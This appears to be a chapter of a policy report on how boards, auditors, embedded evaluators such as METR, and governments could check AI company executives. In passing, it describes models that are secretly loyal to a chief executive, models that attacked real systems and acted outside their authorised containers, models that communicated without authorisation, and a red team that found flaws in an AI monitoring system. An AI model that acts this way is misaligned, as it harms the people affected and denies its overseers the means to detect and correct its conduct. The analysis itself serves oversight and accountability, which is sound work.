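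Board oversight is part of risk governance, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The median company scored 20% for risk governance overall. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, and this 55-point gap was the widest in the study. Governance is probably the easiest area to improve, since improving it requires no new science and banks and airlines have had working models for decades.

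Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for significant actions such as pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. A director who wanted to stop a training run would struggle to show from such a document that the chief executive had broken a rule. The median score for having an executive risk officer, who could bring bad news to the board, was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each.

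The study measures what companies have written, and a board may do far more than its company's framework requires, or less. The scoring also involves judgement, and the documents have changed since the study, Anthropic's several times in 2026. Still, a written role for the board is useful in a dispute. OpenAI's directors had to persuade 770 people in a weekend that their decision was legitimate. A rule that everyone had already read, on what the chief executive must tell the board and what happens if he doesn't, would have given them something better to cite than a sentence about candour.

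## Internal and external auditors

Directors who can't rely on the chief executive for information can turn to an internal auditor, who is a company employee, or an external auditor, who works for a separate organisation. Either could tell directors things that management would rather leave out. So far, most outside checking of AI companies has covered their models rather than their leaders.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

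A model evaluation measures what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding a software flaw, and score the results. METR's *Updates* lists pre-release evaluations of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

If a chief executive spent every weekend using a helpful-only model for a private project, the company's released model would still get the same test scores. To discover the project, somebody would have to read the list of people with access to the helpful-only model, ask why the chief executive is on it and check the usage logs. Testing also can't reveal that someone has copied the weights. It might reveal a secret loyalty, though Lamerton and Roger's auditors missed the one in their study. Even a successful test wouldn't identify the person who ordered the loyalty.

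Auditors of the company examine those lists and logs, along with exemptions, approvals and board papers, and can question staff about them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to test one component and draw conclusions about the whole organisation, because a model that the company never releases can still cause harm. The paper also points out that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. When a developer does open its files, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

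### An internal auditor who answers to the board

WorldCom's internal auditors exposed the company's fraud even though they reported to the finance chief who was running the fraud. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a better reporting line for AI companies. A chief audit executive would plan what to examine over the coming months, concentrating on the largest risks, and the board would approve the plan. The auditors would have access to internal information by design and would report their findings directly to the board.

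Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three layers. The last column below applies their scheme to leadership.

| Layer | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | What they might learn about an executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, refusals, filters | Fast | A hidden loyalty, if the tests can find it |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, protection of weights | More slowly | Unusual access, or an exemption from logging |
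| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation, override controls | Slowest | Who can grant exceptions, and who hears about them |

Audits of a company's systems and decision-making matter most for checking its leadership, and they also cost less than model audits. Model audits need scarce AI specialists and can delay a release. Ordinary security auditors can do much of the system work, and auditors have examined decision-making in banks and listed companies for decades.

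Deciding how often to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company audited once a year would release about three between audits. But more frequent audits would interrupt engineers and safety staff more often. Each auditor who can read code and logs is also one more insider who could leak them. To reduce that risk, the company could give auditors different levels of access, let them read the most sensitive material only in a closed room, or set time limits. Hiring an outside firm for some or all of the work would make the auditors more independent but spread the company's secrets further.

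Internal auditors remain employees, though, and a chief executive can pressure them even if they report directly to the board. Chief executives were the most common source of pressure in the IIA's worldwide survey. Gomez and colleagues cite the researcher Jonas Schuett's warning that real independence may be difficult to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders. The board would at least need sole power to appoint and dismiss the chief audit executive, and to set that person's pay and the department's budget. Even that might achieve little at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg elects the board.

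Some companies already have a reason to build such a department. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to make someone responsible for checking whether they manage systemic risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Each company can choose who does the checking. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing checks covered company governance as well as technical questions.

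### A proposal for outside audits

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to verify what AI companies claim about safety and security. The auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine a company's software, computing hardware and governance. Some of the paper's almost fifty authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which already assess models and would probably gain work from the plan. That is a reason to read the paper's case for more auditing with some care, though few people know more than these authors about what current assessments miss.

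To do this work, auditors might need to interview staff and examine the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. How much access they get would depend on which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit aims for.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues equate with the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole organisation. Auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would assume even less, but neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

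Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out "materially significant deception by the auditee". A company could therefore pass the most demanding audit now available while its chief executive was lying to the auditors. Lower-level audits can still expose a dishonest leader without being able to rule out deception. An auditor who interviews forty engineers at AAL-2, for example, may hear an inconsistent account. Cooper's team at WorldCom found the false entries in this way, by following up an unfamiliar phrase.

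The standards auditors apply matter as much as what they see. Under the proposal, auditors would check a company against its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice. An executive's private use of a model might not violate any company policy, particularly if the executive wrote the policies. Anthropic's RSP, for example, treats controls on the chief executive as a recommendation to the industry, so an auditor who checked only the company's own commitments could find that it complied fully but had no such controls. Best practice would be a better standard, but hardly any company has yet published controls of this kind for others to copy.

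Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose their own tests and widen the scope when they found something unexpected, which would help an auditor who began by examining a model and then found reason to investigate an executive. Findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed. The public might get only a summary, while the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. That distribution suits most audits, but a report about the chief executive should go to independent directors first, as it would in a financial audit.

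### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest thing to such audits so far is a series of reviews in which METR checks Anthropic's own account of the risks from its models. The series began with a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act against people's wishes in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

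In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version. METR says it also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence the public couldn't see.

METR's next review, in May, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and such surveys are unreliable in general. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted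 it because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the work.

In METR's October review of the August report, Jurkovic and colleagues took a similar view of misalignment. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate" to rule out misalignment confidently, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR made small changes to its wording and methods after hearing from Anthropic, but says none of its conclusions changed.

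A reader of the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. Companies have good reason to hide the details of a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but leaving them out also makes the people who run the safeguards look better. METR, an outsider, could report the effect of the omission because it had seen the full text. If management could also have chosen what went into the internal version, METR would have had nothing to compare with the public one.

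The same August report gave the public and METR different impressions of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall speed-up above two was plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording wasn't false, so a reviewer checking only for accuracy might have let it pass.

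The terms had improved by November, when METR published its review of that part of the report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers can therefore judge how much they are taking on trust, although they still can't check a finding that depends on that material.

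METR has also tried the approach on several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might start operating outside human control. Like the reviews of Anthropic's reports, the pilot was about the conduct of AI systems, so METR had a reason to study how the companies monitored their agents, but no particular reason to ask whether a chief executive had exempted anyone from that monitoring.

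### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, to verify its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors some regulators place in banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. By then the company had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and it was working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

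春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR's six-person team uses Anthropic's hardware and has workspace on site. The team can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and Anthropic can no longer veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. METR already knew part of OpenAI's defences. In October it reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood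 Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

An evaluator working inside a company can discover more than a reviewer who only receives a report. With an account on the company's systems, they can open the log behind a claim, and they can ask a nearby engineer why a job ran overnight.

METR's access is based on that of the risk team, which works for Anthropic. If the chief executive hid a project from the risk team, METR's evaluators, who use the same tools, would probably miss it too. An evaluator looking for misconduct by company leaders would need some access that the risk team doesn't have, such as the record of who has exempted which accounts from logging.

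A company also has a legitimate security reason to keep outsiders away from its most sensitive systems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. A chief executive could cite such incidents to limit evaluators' access, and directors might not be able to tell whether the concern was sincere.

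### How independent the evaluators are

The RSP requires outside reviewers of Risk Reports to be free of major conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators in general shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. It doesn't accept cash from AI companies for its assessments but does accept free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Its parent organisation received grants from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former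 chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He and three others wrote the trial report that METR reviewed in 2025.

METR's record counts against the harshest reading of these ties. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in October it said so again on a different subject. METR is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it could presumably pay for its own use of the models. But criticising a survey is easier than accusing a friend's employer of a crime, so personal ties that do little harm to a technical review could matter a great deal if the evidence pointed at the chief executive or his sister.

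METR also has political critics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. Few qualified people have neither this connection nor a past job at an AI company, so a rule excluding anyone with such ties might leave nobody who could do the work.

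Gyges raises two further objections. The first is that METR is too small. It has said it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Six people can't watch a company of that size, but they could watch its leadership, because a handful of executives generate few enough exemptions and unusual requests for a small team to check them all. The second objection, that METR lacks authority, is harder to answer. METR knows that Anthropic can end its access, whereas a bank can't send its regulators away.

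### Who hires the auditor

Financial auditors have long faced a conflict of interest because the companies they examine also pay them. Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its 2000 accounts and about $27 million for other work. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's deals, Enron's chief accounting officer complained about him. Andersen took Bass off Enron matters in March 2001. Enron went bankrupt that December.

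The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002, requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to appoint the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. Committee members must be independent of management. The act also bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, requires the audit firm to replace the partner in charge after five years, and forbids executives to mislead or coerce an auditor. The company still pays the auditor, but a finance chief no longer has the formal power to dismiss a firm that questions the figures. The effect in practice depends on the committee, which may simply accept the finance chief's recommendation.

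Germany had a similar formal separation, but it didn't protect Wirecard's investors. Shareholders of the payments company elected its auditor, EY, on a proposal from the supervisory board, the body that oversees management in a German company. EY approved the accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly in accounts in the Philippines, probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of getting confirmation directly from the Singapore bank then said to hold much of the money.

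Journalists and a second firm, KPMG, did better than EY. The journalists kept publishing evidence of false accounts, and the supervisory board hired KPMG in 2019 for a special investigation. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not verify a large part of the company's reported business, partly because it had not received the documents it needed. Within two months, the Philippine banks told EY that the papers showing the balances were false. EY had always had the right to ask the banks, and the appointment rules gave it some independence from management, but it had still been accepting management's evidence.

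METR refuses cash from the companies it evaluates, but it still depends on them for access. An evaluator that loses access to a leading AI company loses most of what makes its work valuable, and can expect other companies to notice how it behaved. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

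The rule adopted after Enron could be applied fairly easily to embedded evaluators. A committee of directors independent of management would choose the evaluators, and only that committee could dismiss them. It would have to announce any dismissal publicly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already approves outside reviewers of Risk Reports. If it also had the final say on the evaluators inside the company, Amodei could no longer end the arrangement himself.

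### What a leader could keep from an auditor

The documents that outsiders now review contain little about misuse by executives. In Anthropic's August report, the argument that deliberately engineered misalignment poses a low risk takes up less than a page in a chapter of more than sixty pages. A reviewer who divided their time by the length of each claim would spend very little on that argument.

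Even an auditor who went looking would depend on the records. Suppose an improper project leaves *m* entries in a company's logs. The auditor checks a random share *f* of all entries and recognises an improper one with probability *r*. Let *c* be the chance that the project's entries are in the logs the auditor receives, either all of them or none. The auditor then discovers the project with probability

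*c* × (1 − (1 − *f* × *r*)ᵐ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor checks 5% of log entries and recognises half of the improper ones among them. If the logs are certainly complete, the auditor has a 78% chance of detecting a project that leaves sixty improper entries, but only a 2.5% chance of detecting a single entry, such as one grant of access to the weights. Checking every entry would raise the chance for the single entry to 50%. If there is only a 20% chance that the executive's entries are in the logs at all, that 50% falls to 10%, and no amount of checking can raise it above 20%. This suggests checking all of the leadership's sensitive actions instead of a sample, and spending much of the remaining effort on finding out whether the logs are complete.

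Wirecard's auditors could have found out whether the records they were given were complete by writing to a bank. For an AI company, the nearest equivalents are the cloud provider's bills and any copy of the logs held by an outside custodian. Auditors could also choose which engineers to interview and speak to them without management present, but they might still miss a short, private use of a model.

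Auditors could also ask the chief executive to sign a list of every exemption from access controls and logging. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly requires the chief executive and finance chief to certify the company's accounts, with criminal penalties for knowingly signing a false certificate. A dishonest executive could still leave exemptions off the list, but the signature would turn an omission that the executive might explain away as an oversight into a false statement that others could prove.

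A company's statement about whether any executive has standing access to the model weights would be easier to check than most claims about AI risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they don't make structured claims that somebody could cleanly verify, and because no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She is right about misalignment, but whether an executive has standing access is a yes-or-no question that an auditor can answer without understanding the model's motives.

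An auditor who finds something still can't dismiss anyone or shut down a cluster. American securities law addresses this by requiring financial auditors to report outside the company if necessary. If they report a serious illegal act and the board fails to take proper action, they must formally tell the board so. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC, and if it doesn't, the auditors must. METR can publish its conclusions, but it has no comparable legal duty to report evidence against a chief executive to an authority that can act on it.

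## Government access

METR's evaluators can stay at Anthropic only as long as the company lets them, but a government with the right laws doesn't need permission. It can demand records, send inspectors, fine a company that refuses, and order it to switch off a system. As of December 2026, the US government had used few of these powers on AI companies and relied mostly on voluntary agreements.

Governments can test models before release, require reports on how a company uses models internally, inspect records and premises, or order the company to stop. These powers differ greatly in what they could reveal about an executive.

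| Kind of access | What officials get | What it could reveal about an executive |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | A model to examine for a few weeks | Very little, unless the tests find a secret loyalty |
| Reports on internal use | The company's own account of risks and safeguards | Only what the company includes, though a false report may later count as evidence |
| Inspection | Logs, exemptions, approvals and interviews with staff | Private use of a model, copied weights or an exemption from logging |
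| Orders to stop | Control over what the company does next | Nothing new, but an order could end the misconduct |

Inspection is a more promising government check on company leadership than testing or orders, because the evidence of misconduct is mostly in logs and engineers' memories. Testing can't reveal an executive's private use of a helpful-only model, and a government order can stop that use only after someone has discovered it.

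### Early access under the June order

President Donald Trump set the federal policy on testing in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners.

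That part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models. Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, adds that the order gave the government no power to stop a public launch. Some people involved had wanted a mandatory framework. A source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, secured both the voluntary terms and the 30-day limit.

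Officials would learn little about a company's leadership from tests of this kind. The tests measure hacking ability, so they could miss a model's secret loyalty to its developer's chief executive. The 30 days also lead up to a planned release, so the government might never receive a model through this process if the company keeps it for itself, as Anthropic intended with Model 2. Developers can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, but they don't have to.

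The tests and thresholds are classified, which keeps both attackers and the public from studying them. The law firm DWT (2026) points out that officials could widen or narrow the reviews without public notice. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

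### Export controls as a power to stop

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This showed that the government could stop a release after all. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

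The Commerce Department's action is good evidence that officials can overrule an AI company quickly when they want to. But export controls are a poor tool against a company's leaders, because they cover transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals. They might apply if a chief executive copied model weights to a server abroad, but an American chief executive who misuses a model privately in San Francisco exports nothing. Blocking customers' access to a model can also leave it running inside the company, where leaders would be among the few people still able to use it.

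Stopping an executive would take a more precise order, such as one to preserve a set of logs, suspend an account or halt a training run until inspectors have examined it. Prosecutors can already obtain search warrants against chief executives, but they first need evidence of a probable crime. Using a model for hacking is plainly a crime, and the June order makes such cases a priority for the attorney general. But secretly training a model to favour its maker's chief executive may not break any specific law until the model does something illegal.

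### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. The order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) for that day. The accord contains the safety commitments. Its signatories included Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

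Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes parts of the text, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how its parts fit together. The companies agreed to have:

1. internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are;
2. internal oversight staff with enough authority to deal with the risks they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work;
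4. a board committee to review the findings of internal and external auditors.

The board committee could help most against a chief executive, because it lets auditors report to the directors. It would help less at Meta and SpaceX, where Zuckerberg and Musk can replace the directors.

The external auditor has a narrower task. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the auditors would assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive would pass that test if its designers had intended the loyalty.

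Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but her criticism is sound. The rules Congress adopted after Enron dealt with these same questions for financial auditors.

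Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He told reporters the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Competitors have a motive to expose one another's failures but can't read one another's logs. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

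The signatories left open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. Until that changes, a chief executive who ignores the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure, but the accord itself sets no penalty.

### Reports on internal use

California, New York and the European Union have gone further than the US federal government in requiring companies to report on internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares their rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has almost the same text on internal deployment.

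Both laws require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of models. Before developers use a model extensively inside the company, they must review whether their safeguards are adequate. They must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". In California, these reports go to the Office of Emergency Services.

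The laws require developers to follow their plans but, as Delaney and colleagues note, set no minimum standard for what a plan contains. A company could comply with a plan that placed no restrictions on its chief executive. Quarterly reports may also arrive too late. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and six weeks is less than half the time between reports.

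California's incident rules work faster. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or seriously hurt. But unauthorised access to model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, and an executive could argue that access they had approved for themselves was authorised. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. That is trivial for a leading AI company, although a finding that its leaders had lied to the state could hurt them far more.

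The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about insiders. Signatories must protect their models against insider threats, describe their security measures to the European AI Office and explain how they use a model to develop or oversee other models. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The code binds only companies that sign it, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It is unclear whether the Act covers purely internal use.

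Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers are much stronger than those in the June order, but they would still be of limited use if a company in California kept a model in-house and the Commission didn't know it existed.

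Delaney and colleagues propose a fuller report for all three sets of rules. Developers would tell regulators how many people have each level of access, how the company logs their activity, and how many security violations it has recorded. Most of this would go in a confidential annex, because a public list of safeguards could help a malicious employee get around them. The annex would be more useful against leadership if it listed executives' access and exemptions separately. A regulator who learned that three people could use a helpful-only model without logging would have good reason to ask who they were.

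### What Anthropic did not tell Congress

Members of Congress have asked for similar information. In August 2026 a group led by Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, wrote to Anthropic about incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic answered two weeks later. In his reply of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he had asked for and had not fully answered most of the questions.

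According to Casar, Anthropic did not say how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year, whether it had told any government body about such incidents, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Casar also says Anthropic did not fully answer a question about when staff must pass incidents up to leadership and report them to the government. An investigator would need that answer to establish what executives had known.

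Anthropic disclosed that the earliest incident was in April and that nobody detected it for about three months. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It also told Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. He objected that outsiders couldn't test this claim without the logs.

Casar's letter gives only one side of the exchange. Anthropic had promised an independent review by METR, and it may have had good reasons not to publish logs of successful attacks. But it could have offered to show them to members of Congress in private. In August, OpenAI published a full technical report on its own incidents. It acknowledged that an internal team had seen the models communicating without authorisation in late May and that nobody had escalated the significance of this.

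A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party normally decides whether to do so. If a company resists, the dispute can last for months or years, and the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute anyone for contempt. Congress is therefore better able to investigate a company executive's conduct afterward than to stop it while it is happening.

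### Inspectors who work at the plant

Resident inspectors can gather information on site instead of requesting it by letter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing its own staff at nuclear power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Most sites have at least two inspectors, who watch the control room, attend meetings, read maintenance records and follow up on anything that looks unusual.

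NRC rules require the operator to give these inspectors office space and the same access to the plant as regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, which prohibits the kind of advance notice that spoiled the tests at Y-12. The NRC pays the inspectors and forbids them to own shares in the companies they oversee. It moves them to another site after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The industry covers most of the NRC's budget through compulsory fees, but an operator can't withhold its fee because it dislikes an inspector's findings.

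The NRC can also order a plant to shut down. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The reactors stayed shut for about two years, and in 1988 the president of the company that ran the plant resigned and its chairman retired early. The NRC acted on a tip because its resident inspectors had not uncovered the problem, so even with permanent inspectors it depended on a witness.

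Access and authority are of little use if the regulator is reluctant to act on what it suspects, as a later case showed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole nearly through the lid of the reactor vessel. Resident inspectors had missed it, and the operator later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information. Months earlier, NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency did so largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

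A resident inspector at an AI company could have an account showing every grant of access to the model weights, every exemption from logging and every training job, including those that executives ordered. The inspector could visit unannounced, talk to engineers alone and freeze a suspicious job for a day while asking about it.

AI companies would be harder to inspect than nuclear plants in some ways. An executive can copy a model's weights to another building, which isn't possible with a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can check a plant against detailed technical rules and suspend its operator's licence, but the United States has no such rules or licences for AI companies. The government would also have to hire people who understand how companies train models, and those companies can pay them far more. Inspectors who hope to work for the company later have a reason to be lenient.

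### When officials want the same thing

Officials may want the models for themselves, although everything so far assumes that they want to restrain the executive. A government that can examine a powerful AI system can learn what it would be useful for, and if it can also stop a company's releases, it can use that power to bargain. DWT raises the question of whether officials will use the early-access reviews to impose informal requirements or extract concessions from developers.

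The same government is also a customer. A June 2026 memorandum directs agencies to give military and intelligence staff the most advanced AI systems, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on national security. The memorandum also calls for responsible use and clear accountability, and it is legitimate for a country to want good technology for its defence. But the NSA's director decides which models qualify for early access based on their hacking abilities, and the NSA has its own uses for models that are good at hacking. An official in that position could press a company to keep a dangerous model available when a neutral inspector would want it locked away.

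Officials have tried to turn routine powers of inspection against their opponents before. President Richard Nixon's White House wanted the taxes of several hundred supporters of his election rival investigated, and in September 1972 his lawyer, John Dean, gave a list of their names to Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service. The attempt failed because Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary and they agreed to do nothing with it. A president who could read the logs of an AI company used by a billion people would have a far more tempting source of information about opponents than tax records.

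Officials may also share an executive's aims or owe the executive something. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Large donations are legal, and no evidence links this one to a favour. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic shows that the administration doesn't always side with AI companies. Even so, an inspector who found evidence against a major donor would report to officials with a reason to ignore it.

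The worst outcome would be a bargain in which a chief executive offers officials private use of a model and they keep what they know from the public in return. Government access would then protect the misconduct, because directors and journalists would assume that someone in authority had already checked. Trump has suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the accord. Its value as a safeguard would depend heavily on who could appoint and dismiss its members, which he hasn't settled publicly.

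### Spreading access across branches and parties

One answer is to ensure that no single official controls the access. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers share information with several independent parties about their models' capabilities and how those capabilities are used. In the United States, these parties could include congressional leaders from both parties, a bipartisan regulatory commission, and inspectors general, who investigate their own agencies. The states and foreign governments could add bodies that the president can't dismiss.

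The case for several bodies resembles the case for several reviewers inside a company. Suppose each body has a 30% chance of ignoring evidence against an executive and a 2% chance of abusing its access. With one body, the evidence goes nowhere 30% of the time. With four that decide independently, all of them ignore it only 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the four abuses its access rises to

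1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

The independence of the bodies again matters more than their number. If one political faction has a 20% chance of controlling all four bodies and protecting the executive, no one acts on the evidence at least 20% of the time, however many bodies receive it. All of these figures are invented, but events in 2025 suggest that the risk of common control is real. In January Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general at once without giving Congress the legally required notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the officials. In June he dismissed a Democratic member of the NRC, whose rules allow no party more than three of its five seats.

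Congress already has a procedure for sharing the most sensitive secrets across parties. The president can limit briefings on covert operations to eight members: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of both parties on the intelligence committees. The opposition gets information this way but often can't use it. In 2003 the Democratic senator Jay Rockefeller learned about a secret surveillance programme in a restricted briefing. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't properly evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff. Members briefed on a suspicious training run would have the same problem unless they could bring their own experts.

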